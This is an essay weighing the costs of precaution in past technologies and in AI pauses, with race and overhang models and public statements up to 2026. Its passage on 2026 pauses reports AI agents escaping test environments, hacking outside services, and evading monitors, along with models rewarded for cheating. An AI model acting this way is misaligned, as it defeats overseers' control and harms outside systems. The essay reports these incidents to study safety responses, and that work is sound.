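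The principle is hard to apply because one technology often has both kinds of effect. Faster computers made the internet possible, and with it the community of people who study AI risk. Bostrom replied that existing hardware was probably good enough for such uses. Kenzi Amodei, who contributed her objections to the summary, thought people in the 1800s could have said the same about their machines. Scanning a human brain and running it as software might produce an AI with human values, but developers who only partly succeed might instead learn to build a brain-like AI that nobody understands. Putting technologies in the right order requires predicting such side effects, so Dertouzos's doubts about foresight apply here too.

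In a review also called *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) found some logic in the arguments of Bostrom and Yudkowsky but repeated his 2010 complaint that they had shown how terrible the worst case would be, then often discussed it as if they had shown it to be likely. He also thought their arguments applied to systems that single-mindedly maximise a reward, not to AI in general.

### Which premises have events tested?

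In 2000, Joy thought the breakthrough to self-replicating nanotechnology would quite likely come within 20 years. It has not come, while AI has advanced enormously. This makes Bostrom's 2003 argument much less urgent, because nanotechnology was the main danger that superintelligence was needed to prevent. Engineered diseases and nuclear war could still take nanotechnology's place in the argument.

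The evidence so far supports Goertzel's expectation of a somewhat gradual path. Developers have released a long series of increasingly capable systems and, as Koh and Sanguanmoo noted, people have learned a great deal from building them. This is evidence against the view that the first broadly capable AI would take off before people could examine it. It provides little evidence about Goertzel's other two disputed premises, because both sides expected weaker systems to be survivable and nobody has yet seen an AI go from human level to superintelligence.

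The evidence on Hanson and Yudkowsky's question is mixed. Amodei's suggestion to wait before a new model helps build its successor makes sense only if AI has begun to contribute to its own development, as Yudkowsky predicted. But large companies are doing this in close competition, which is nearer to Hanson's picture than to a small team with a secret breakthrough. The 18-month takeoff in Gan's scenario would be far slower than the days that Bostrom considered possible in 2003, but it might still leave too little time for safety research that nobody had begun. Gan's scenario is also a forecast, so it can't confirm either side.

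The belief that nobody would stop voluntarily has mostly proved correct. The 2023 call for a halt did not lead to one. Anthropic later postponed a stage of its own training, so individual developers can sometimes slow down even when the whole industry doesn't.

Developers also went ahead without the proof of safety that the institute's followers had demanded of Goertzel. Amodei's proposals rely on testing instead, but his critics doubt that tests can reveal a model's dangers. Developers have gone beyond the tools that Karnofsky preferred and now sell agents that carry out long tasks on their own, because customers want the work done, not just a plan to approve.

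## What has caution cost in practice?

People who argued about superintelligence before 2014 had no similar cases to study, but there is a record of caution about other technologies. Biologists once halted some of their own experiments, India went without a vitamin-enriched rice, and Japan shut down its nuclear plants. In 2026 two AI companies paused some of their training. In each case we can ask what people delayed, what they learned in the meantime, and who was worse off because of the delay.

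### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to do this with DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents. The bacteria he meant to use can live in the human gut, and a colleague warned him that they might escape and spread cancer. Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking biologists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and the other would put DNA from animal viruses into them. Most other genetic research continued.

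The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 about 140 scientists, along with lawyers and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work under safeguards that became stricter as the suspected danger grew. The riskier experiments required sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. A few experiments remained banned. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into rules for the researchers it funded.

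Biologists used those seven months to design safeguards but learned little about the danger itself, which they studied later while working under those safeguards. By 1979 tests had shown that DNA from a mouse tumour virus was far less infectious inside bacteria than on its own, and the institutes began to relax the rules. Berg later wrote that scientists had carried out hundreds of millions of such experiments without incident.

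Caution mostly hindered researchers, and the rules probably hindered them more than the moratorium did. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to make insulin in bacteria had to fly to a high-security laboratory in England to try its experiment. A rival team at the company Genentech and a Californian hospital avoided the strictest rules by building the insulin gene chemically, and it succeeded that year. People with diabetes lost little, because they could use insulin from pigs and cattle until American regulators approved the new kind in 1982. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, nevertheless came to regret the moratorium as an overreaction.

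### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is a genetically modified rice whose grains contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency can blind children and make them less likely to survive infections. Scientists announced the rice in 2000, but environmental groups campaigned against it, and more than a decade later no country had approved it for planting.

Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, estimated what the delay in introducing Golden Rice had cost India. Using an option-value model, they calculated that the perceived costs of introducing the rice must have been at least $199 million a year to justify waiting about ten years. They inferred this figure from the delay itself rather than measuring any damage the rice would have done, and took it as a sign of the opponents' economic power.

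They estimated the loss to health at about 1.4 million years of life over the decade, or nearly 12,000 for each month of delay. At that rate, even a pause as short as the biologists' moratorium would have led to the loss of more than 80,000 years of life. These losses fell on poor families, most of whom had no say in the decision.

The libertarian magazine Reason presented these figures as losses caused by delaying the rice. But opposition and regulation caused the whole loss only if farmers would otherwise have had a good crop to plant from the start. The first version contained very little beta-carotene, and scientists did not announce one with up to 23 times as much until 2005. When Indian breeders later crossed an early line of the improved rice with a popular local variety, the plants grew stunted and pale. If the rice could have been in use for only half of the decade, the loss from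 the delay falls from 1.4 million years of life to about 700,000, which is still enormous. In a reply to critics, Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) maintained that misguided regulation had caused the loss of millions of healthy years of life and billions of dollars.

New evidence did not end the delay. Food regulators in Australia, Canada and the United States judged Golden Rice safe to eat in 2017 and 2018. The Philippines became the first country to allow commercial planting in 2021, but a court there revoked the permit in 2024. Waiting has option value only if people will change their decision in response to new evidence, and many opponents of Golden Rice objected to genetic modification itself.

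### Japan's reactors after Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Over the next 14 months Japan stopped all its other reactors, which together with Fukushima had supplied nearly a third of the country's power. Power companies burned imported fossil fuels instead and raised electricity prices, by as much as 38% in some regions.

Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, studied who was harmed by the higher prices. Prices rose more in regions that had relied more on nuclear power, so the economists could compare the effects across regions. Where electricity became more expensive, people used less of it, and more of them died in very cold weather. The economists estimated at least 1,280 additional deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 large cities with 28% of Japan's population. If people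 elsewhere reacted the same way, the national figure would be about 4,600.

In a brief for the Cato Institute, a free-market American think tank, they compared deaths from the shutdown with those from the accident. The evacuation led to an estimated 1,232 deaths, and radiation was projected to eventually cause another 130. When they extended their estimate to the whole country, they concluded that the shutdown had probably killed more people than the accident.

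That comparison doesn't settle whether the shutdown was a mistake, because closing the other reactors could not save anyone from an accident that had already happened. The break-even rule compares the 4,600 deaths with the deaths the shutdown could still prevent. If another accident would have killed about 1,400 people, the shutdown would have had to prevent more than three accidents in four years to break even, which is very unlikely. If an accident near Tokyo could have killed 100,000 people, lowering the chance of one by 4.6 percentage points over the four years would have been enough. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi left the comparison with the accident out of the abstract of the later version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, and described the avoided deaths as a health benefit of nuclear power.

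The estimate also leaves out deaths from air pollution, which would make the shutdown look worse. Most of the deaths attributed to the accident came from the evacuation, which was itself a precaution.

Japan learned from the Fukushima accident. A new regulator issued stricter standards for earthquakes and tsunamis in July 2013, but the first reactor to meet them did not restart until August 2015. Until then, households kept paying for replacement fuel, including those near reactors that later passed.

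### When caution came too late

The European Environment Agency has collected cases in which governments waited too long. Its first volume, published in 2001, drew 12 lessons from 14 case studies. In some of these cases, officials had ignored clear evidence of danger, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. The agency added more cases, including lead in petrol, in *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013).

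Asbestos shows how much harm delay can do. A British factory inspector warned about the dust in 1898, and Britain banned the last common type in 1999. The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. According to a Dutch estimate cited in the agency's first volume, a ban in 1965, when the link to a deadly cancer was plausible but unproven, would have meant about 34,000 fewer victims in the country, or roughly 1,200 for each year of delay. It would also have saved 41 billion guilders (about €19 billion) in building work and compensation. Much of the harm fell on shipyard and factory workers and their families.

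Critics of precaution reply that governments also restrict many things that turn out to be safe. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner tested this claim in the 2013 volume by examining 88 alleged false alarms, cases where someone had claimed that a government regulated a danger that did not exist. In most cases, they found that the danger was real, that scientists had not yet settled whether it was, or that the government had never regulated it. They judged only four to be false alarms, over swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease.

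In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and the vaccine caused several hundred cases of a paralysing nerve disease, some of them fatal. The other three false alarms mainly cost money. Hansen and Tickner concluded that fear of false alarms is no reason to avoid precaution.

Their review refutes many of the critics' examples, but it doesn't show that only four in 88 precautions are mistaken, because they examined alleged false alarms rather than a sample of all precautions. They also counted a serious mistake the same as a trivial one. And a precaution against a real danger can still do more harm than good. For example, closing nuclear reactors was not a false alarm, since reactors can melt down, even if the higher electricity prices that followed harmed people's health.

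The European Environment Agency's chapter *More or less precaution?* attributes opposition to precaution partly to interests that see only short-term costs, and partly to scientists who demand very strong evidence before they accept that something is harmful. That demand led to many deaths from asbestos, but with Golden Rice, it was the technology's opponents whom no amount of evidence satisfied.

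### What the record leaves out

All these cases come from a biased record. People eventually see whether a technology they go ahead with does harm, but they usually don't see the disaster they avoided or the benefit they lost by holding one back.

| | The technology would have been harmful | The technology would have been safe |
|---|---|---|
| People went ahead | Visible victims | Visible benefits |
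| People held back | A disaster that never happened | A benefit that nobody received |

Suppose regulators permanently forbid 100 technologies. They have done very well if 80 would have been disastrous and badly if 80 would have been harmless, but later historians will find 100 unused technologies in either case. A collection of cases will always seem to support more caution if it consists of harms that people discovered too late, and less if it consists of useful products that regulators delayed.

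Researchers can estimate how much harm caution prevented by comparing a cautious country with less cautious ones. West German pharmacies began selling the sedative thalidomide in 1957. In the United States, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, repeatedly asked the manufacturer for more evidence and did not approve the drug. Doctors then discovered that thalidomide caused severe birth defects. More than 10,000 children worldwide were born with them, but only about 17 in the United States, most of whose mothers had taken samples that the manufacturer had given to doctors.

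A temporary halt also leaves better evidence than a permanent ban. Because biologists resumed their work, we know that the danger they feared was small, at least under the conditions in which they later worked. Economists could estimate what Golden Rice might have achieved because it existed, but they can't do this for a medicine if research stopped before anyone invented it. The evidence is even more skewed for a technology that might cause extinction, because nobody would survive a failure to study it or to compare cautious countries with the others.

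### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a controlled environment. They hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as well as four other services, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic then held back several parts of their work:

| What the company held back | Stated reason | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face attack and the need for stronger safeguards | Two weeks, with the largest planned run on hold for longer |
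| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model had reached the internet through a configuration error | 11 days |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not stay within its authorisation well enough | Cancelled, with a successor nearly two months later |
| Anthropic: outside tests of unreleased models' hacking abilities | Models had broken into real computer systems during tests | No dates published, but over by 31 August |
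| Anthropic: higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | The same incidents | Several weeks, and longer for some tasks |
| Anthropic: first stage of training its next model | Better security and alignment, without any new incident | At least six weeks |

Neither company has published a sum of money for any of these decisions.

OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), where it said that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The only figure it gave was for monitoring, which uses about 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. Smaller training runs and work on products continued during the pause. OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

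The best measurement of a restriction's effect comes from the week after 7 August, when OpenAI limited work on Astra, its most capable model, to more secure environments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that computing for Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while computing for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that other models had been using about 2.9 times as much computing as Astra-class models, so total use fell by only about 2%.

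The restriction therefore left very few machines idle. But researchers presumably valued the Astra work more than the work that replaced it, since they had chosen it first, so the real loss was greater than 2%. OpenAI reduced the risk with little loss if the machines moved to much less dangerous models, but if those models are nearly as dangerous, the risk fell by less than the 59.2% implies.

The September pause was shorter and covered more. It ran from 20 September to 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software, escaped from their restricted environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and cut its models off from the internet before resuming training. One of the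 flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use, so people outside the company also benefited.

The repairs may not have been complete. On 22 October, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). They had found several more weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

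OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) linked the decision to a wider push to slow the development of autonomous systems. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Customers could use GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, so for some weeks they lacked only the improvements.

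OpenAI's caution with Astra also had drawbacks for people outside the company. When OpenAI restricted the hacking abilities of the released version, it conceded that this would also stop some businesses and public agencies from finding weaknesses in their own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The restriction does not protect these organizations from attackers who use other AI systems.

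### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its models had gained access to real computer systems during tests run by outside organisations. It suspended outside testing of its unreleased models' hacking abilities and briefly stopped its own testing too. It also paused training these models on the riskier reinforcement learning tasks. Nolan (2026) described Anthropic as the second leading laboratory to reveal that it had paused advanced training over such attacks.

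Before resuming, Anthropic built software that monitors for escape attempts. In the company's own tests, the software blocks the attempt, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asked its outside testers to check before each evaluation that their test environments are sealed. By 31 August most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk tasks were still waiting for human review or better monitoring software. Suspending the outside tests also had a downside for safety, because independent experts could learn less about what the new models could do during the suspension.

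An earlier halt at Anthropic shows more clearly what a company can learn by stopping. In April, before these incidents came to light, it stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month because it was producing them faster than it could check them. It found problems in more than 10% of the tasks in use, including some that rewarded a model for cheating. Faults of the kind it repaired can make a model dangerous. In a separate experiment, a model that Anthropic deliberately trained on tasks that allow cheating broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems in simulations.

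We can also roughly estimate how much engineering time the spring effort took. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. If the engineers were away from their usual work for two months, that took about 25 person-years. Customers had to wait longer for the new features.

Before its shares began trading on 19 November, Anthropic told investors that it had delayed the first stage of training a new model by more than a month to protect the model from theft. It warned that such pauses could postpone revenue and leave it behind competitors, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports. It still raised $81 billion, a record for an initial public offering, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's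 latest AI model*.

On 30 November Anthropic announced the six-week delay, moving the start of training from November to January. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026) says that no incident prompted the delay and that the company may extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. The company's shares rose 8%. This suggests investors did not expect the delay to be very expensive, but share prices move for many reasons, and a loss to patients or other users would hardly affect them.

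### When was caution cheap?

The biologists' moratorium and the AI pauses seem to have done much less harm than the delay of Golden Rice or the closure of Japan's reactors. They were short and covered only part of the work. The people who stopped had a fairly clear idea of what would let them start again, such as an agreed set of safeguards or a round of security tests. Substitutes were available in the meantime, such as insulin from pigs or an earlier AI model, and few people urgently needed what was being held back.

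Most of these features matter because they affect how much benefit people lose during a delay. That loss is roughly the length of the delay, multiplied by the number of people waiting and by what each would gain per year beyond what a substitute already provides. Suppose a new treatment would give a million people a tenth of a healthy year each annually, and an older treatment provides four-fifths of that gain. In a six-month delay, they would lose 10,000 healthy years in total. Without the older treatment, they would lose 50,000 in six months and a million in ten years.

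A condition for resuming a paused technology helps only if people can meet it quickly. After Japan wrote standards for restarting its reactors, the first restart under them took two more years. A substitute also has to be affordable and reach the people who need it. Japan could replace its nuclear power with fossil fuels, but some people could not afford heating. India already gave children vitamin A capsules, but these did not reach every child who needed them.

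These cases are weak evidence for anything more precise. There are only a handful, and two companies in one industry account for all the recent ones. The features also tend to occur together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. For example, people are likely to keep a halt short if they expect it to cause large losses. Economists have carefully estimated losses only for the two cases where they were large, and not for the moratorium or the AI pauses, so part of the difference may come from this gap in the research.

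The AI companies also chose when to pause, what to pause, and what to publish about it. It is too early to see some of the possible harms of these pauses, such as a scientific result delayed by a year because a model was released that much later.

Even if the pauses caused only small losses, we can't estimate the losses from a much longer one by simple multiplication. In August, other models could use most of the computing that OpenAI withdrew from Astra, because the restriction covered only Astra. A halt on every advanced model would leave less useful work for the computers to run. If it lasted ten years, the people waiting for better AI would include patients whose diseases it might have helped to cure.

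## Why do people who agree to be careful disagree about what follows?

In 2010 a commenter on LessWrong noticed that both sides of the climate debate were calling for caution. One side wanted governments to leave their policies alone until scientists knew more. The other wanted governments to act fast to slow the very quick changes humans were already making to the atmosphere. The commenter saw the same split over AI and compared it to a group of people driving blindfolded at full speed. One of them, who says he can see out of the window, shouts that there may be a cliff ahead, and the others tell him not to be hasty.

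People who agree to be careful want to avoid reckless change, but they disagree about which changes are reckless. Some treat existing policy as the safe starting point and see a carbon tax or a pause on AI as the gamble, while others treat the existing state of the world as the safe starting point and see rising emissions or ever larger AI models that way. The two groups would give the same advice about a technology that isn't changing, but conflicting advice about one that is changing fast under existing policy.

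The commenter conceded that a government would be much worse off if it changed course every time a crank predicted doom. So someone who agrees to be careful still needs several more premises to recommend a policy.

### From "be careful" to a policy

Someone who agrees to be careful still has to decide how likely a disaster is without a precautionary measure, how much the measure would lower that probability, and how rivals would respond. They also have to decide whose losses from delay to count and what evidence would justify ending the measure.

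Suppose a disaster has a 10% probability and would destroy 1,000 units of value, so the expected loss is 100 units. Safety tests would remove a twentieth of that risk, worth 5 units, and would sacrifice 0.3 units. A one-year pause would remove another tenth of the original risk, worth 10 units, and would sacrifice 4. Both measures pass the break-even rule. The table changes one premise at a time.

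| Premise that changes | New assumption | Value of the pause | Cost of the pause | Policy that follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 10 | 4 | Tests and a one-year pause |
| Chance of disaster | 1% | 1 | 4 | Tests only |
| Effect of the pause | It removes a fiftieth of the risk | 2 | 4 | Tests only |
| Response of rivals | They carry on and add 1.5 percentage points of risk | −5 | 4 | Tests, and talks with the rivals |
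| Losses from delay | Patients waiting for new medicines raise the cost | 10 | 20 | Tests, and more money for safety research |
| Evidence that ends the pause | Nobody can name any, so it lasts ten years with no further benefit | 10 | 40 | Tests, until someone names a condition for ending a pause |

The tests pass in every row because they require little sacrifice, while the pause passes only in the first row. People with very different beliefs can therefore support the tests together, and may think they agree more than they do.

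Differences can also cancel out. Someone who puts the risk at 1% but expects a pause to remove all of it would value the pause at 10 units, the same as in the first row. Knowing how worried a person is about AI is not enough to predict which policy she will support.

Even someone who cares only about existential risk has to compare the danger from AI with other dangers. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) guesses that superintelligence would carry a 50% risk if it arrived immediately, and that each year of safety research would lower this by about one percentage point. Using the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, the paper puts the risk added by each year of delay at about 0.0001 points from natural disasters and 0.001 from nuclear war. Delay then clearly lowers the total risk, unless other new technologies, such as engineered diseases, add about a point a year. Even if the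 guess about safety research were several hundred times too high, the research would still remove more risk than nuclear war and natural disasters add. But the calculation assumes that the extra year goes into safety research and that no rival uses it to get ahead.

### Why rivals cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem as a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, defined as skill minus safety, wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

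Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own, and all teams start with the same level of safety. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing, so it gains *se*ε/μ. But it would have won anyway one time in *n*, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

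*s* = μ / (*en*),

or at full safety if this exceeds 1. With two bitter rivals and a μ of 1, *s* is one-half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five it is 80%.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know their own skill or everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Range of skill (μ) | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
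|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

Less enmity between teams always lowers the danger. A wider range of skill among them does too, because cutting corners then makes less difference to who wins. Having fewer teams usually also helps. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest that teams merge, share discoveries or agree on common aims.

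They found, surprisingly, that information makes the race more dangerous. When everyone knows everyone's skill, the leading team takes only as much care as its lead allows. Its safety equals its lead divided by *e*, so a team that is 0.3 ahead of a bitter rival has only a 30% chance of avoiding disaster. This counts against Hanson's advice to keep rivals close, because the leader has the least room for caution in a close race.

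The percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes that the winner takes everything, that each team chooses its level of safety only once, and that teams know how dangerous their shortcuts are. Real companies can release a series of products, watch one another and change course.

Information about a rival's progress is dangerous in a single race, but it can be useful when firms choose repeatedly and have an agreement to check. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a recent model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. If the risk is low, they may race forever, but a high risk rules this out. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace, presumably because neither can tell whether the other is still holding back.

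The same paper divides the pressure to race into three parts: impatience for future profits, harm that falls on others, and the prize for beating a rival. An agreement among rivals can weaken the contest between them, but it doesn't make a company pay for harm to outsiders. Even a company with no rivals might therefore go faster than the public would want. For this reason, some people support regulation whether or not the race ends.

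People also behave this way in experiments. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose in each round between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. A player who always chose the safe move would be two steps behind after four rounds if their opponent always chose the unsafe one. Risk appetite alone did not explain the unsafe choices. Participants also responded to their opponent's moves, feared falling behind, and tended to continue as they had begun. The experiment was only a game, and company directors answer to boards and shareholders, but it suggests that even people who dislike risk may stop being careful when they can't trust a rival to be careful too.

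### Does a pause store up a sudden jump?

A pause that binds every rival would solve the problem of the race, but critics think AI might improve very suddenly when the pause ends. If governments stopped developers from training larger models for several years while engineers kept making better chips, developers could then use all the extra computing power at once. People call this stored potential an overhang.

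A commenter on *Against “argument from overhang risk”* roughly estimated that if three new generations of chips arrived during a three-year pause, each four times as good as the last, a billion dollars would buy 4³ = 64 times as much computing power at the end. The commenter also expected a pause to cover only the largest training runs, so researchers and hobbyists would keep finding ways to get more out of existing models.

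More computing power does not guarantee a jump in progress. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* gives two conditions for a restriction to cause faster progress later. The restriction must end suddenly or developers must evade it, and they must then be able to catch up with where they would have been without it. At one extreme, developers return to the old path as soon as the pause ends. At the other, progress resumes at its old speed, so a three-year pause delays every later advance by three years. *Cruxes for overhang* places the actual outcome between these extremes without specifying where.

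Catching up is dangerous because people would have less time to learn from each new system. *AI pause will likely backfire* attributes almost all of the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI (AI with the wrong goals) to sudden jumps in ability. After a jump, researchers have to deal with several years' worth of new dangers at once.

Whether a pause leaves people better prepared depends on how much they learn during it. Suppose researchers learn *b* units a year while AI is advancing and *a* units a year during a pause. Without a pause, AI reaches a certain level in three years, by which time they have learned 3*b*. With a three-year pause, they learn 3*a* first and then more while developers catch up:

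| Time developers take to catch up after the pause | Total learned by the same level of AI | The pause leaves people better prepared if |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 3*a* + 0.5*b* | *a* is more than 83% of *b* |
| Two years | 3*a* + 2*b* | *a* is more than 33% of *b* |
| Three years, the old speed | 3*a* + 3*b* | They learn anything at all |

The overhang argument against a pause works only if AI progress rebounds quickly afterward and people learn little during the pause. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* accuses people who use the argument of letting a side effect outweigh the pause's main effect, which is to slow AI down. A side effect can be larger, but people who use the argument have to show that this one is.

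Historical evidence is of little help. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* looks for similar jumps elsewhere and finds none. This is only mildly reassuring, because governments have rarely stopped a technology for years while its main ingredient kept getting cheaper. The biologists' moratorium in 1974 was far too short to test the idea.

A government could also design a pause to avoid the jump. The proposal for a ten-year halt would make manufacturers switch to chips that cannot practically train new models, so less usable computing power would build up. Regulators could instead raise the limit on computing power in small steps, as under Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit. Both designs require governments to keep control for longer, which worries people who think a pause might never end.

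### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom favours a short pause near the end, but he gives a long list of ways pauses, or campaigns for them, could do harm. Many involve rivals. Work might move to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative countries, or go underground. A national security exemption might shift it from companies to armed forces, which would be less open and more interested in weapons. Two countries might agree to stop and then cheat, or come into conflict over accusations of cheating.

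Other failures would make people less willing to be careful later. If a pause came too early, they might conclude that it had been pointless and refuse another one when it mattered. If nobody heeded the warnings and no catastrophe followed, the people who gave them would lose credibility. Badly designed rules could take up engineers' time with paperwork that doesn't reduce the real dangers.

A pause might also become permanent. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. This could happen even without weakness of will if the people in charge were always healthy and middle-aged, because each generation of leaders might find it sensible to wait a few more decades.

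Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of these failures is, so the length of the list proves little. Some of them result from too little control, such as rivals ignoring a pause, and others from too much, such as a pause leading to tyranny. He also acknowledges that a failed campaign could do good, for example by attracting money for safety research as a more acceptable alternative.

The risks differ with who does the pausing:

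| Who pauses | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The leading developer, on its own | Needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up | May last only as long as a short lead |
| One government | Can last longer and bind every company in the country | Bureaucracy, military exemptions, work moving abroad |
| Governments together | Can bind rivals in different countries | Cheating, or control so tight that the pause never ends |

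Bostrom finds a pause by the leading developer relatively attractive, but he thinks any lead is now only a few months. That leaves little time for the safety work he wants done once a dangerous system exists.

Many supporters of a coordinated pause accept much of this criticism. One critic of an immediate pause, replying to *AI pause will likely backfire*, agrees that nobody could yet monitor or enforce it, and that a halt by one company or country would favour the least responsible developers. The critic would support a pause only as a chance to set up institutions that reduce the risk after it ends. On this view, the objections are a reason to build an inspection system before asking anyone to stop.

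Imperfect inspection can still deter cheating. Suppose a country would gain 10 units by cheating undetected and lose 30 if inspectors caught it. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the chance of being caught is below one in four. Bostrom thinks that if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, both might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest computing centres were idle. Checking that is much simpler than checking whether a model is safe. But inspectors could miss small secret projects, and these become more capable as computing gets cheaper.

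### Public agreement from 2015 to 2026

In 2015, people who disagreed about the danger of AI largely agreed about what to do. Scott Alexander's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015) found that sceptics kept saying that human-level AI was a long way off and that banning AI research would be foolish. He agreed with both points, and said that the leading people who worried about AI did too. Both sides thought that a few bright people should begin preliminary work on the problem and that nobody should panic, though they differed in which point they stressed.

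One of Alexander's examples was Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic who then headed Facebook's AI laboratory. LeCun wanted researchers to design precautions and set up ethics panels even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very distant. The remaining disagreement was about when to start, which Alexander attributed mostly to different expectations about takeoff. People who expected a sudden takeoff wanted the research finished beforehand.

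The agreement was genuine, but it was only about the cost of a few salaries. That cost passes the break-even rule under almost any estimate of the danger, so the two sides didn't have to settle the other premises. The Future of Life Institute's *What AI researchers say about risks from AI* (2015) quoted Alexander's comparison and welcomed the lack of controversy. In 2023 the same institute organised a much more controversial request.

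The open letter of March 2023 called for a halt of at least six months to the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The signatories wanted all the main developers to take part, outsiders to be able to verify the halt, and governments to impose one if the laboratories refused. People could sign for different reasons. Some wanted time to write safety standards, while others wanted a much longer halt and saw six months as a first step.

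In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published another statement, a single sentence calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, though none had signed the March letter. They could agree about the size of the danger without agreeing to stop anything, because the May statement proposed no measures.

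The Future of Life Institute went further in October 2025 and called for a ban on superintelligence. Signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, wanted the ban to last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and strong public support for doing so. Unlike a six-month pause, the ban is tied to evidence that would end it. But the proposal doesn't define how broad the consensus must be or who decides, so among people who agree on the wording, some could expect the ban to last five years and others could expect it to be permanent.

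By September 2026, the heads of some leading AI companies were calling for a slower pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on how fast to advance, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported that Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier and promised to match that commitment. The two companies thus made firm promises only on the measure that each could adopt without slowing down.

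Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. His argument depends on each company stopping when it should. That is most plausible when a danger would mainly hurt the company's own customers, and least plausible when the company could gain a lot by going ahead and outsiders would bear most of the harm.

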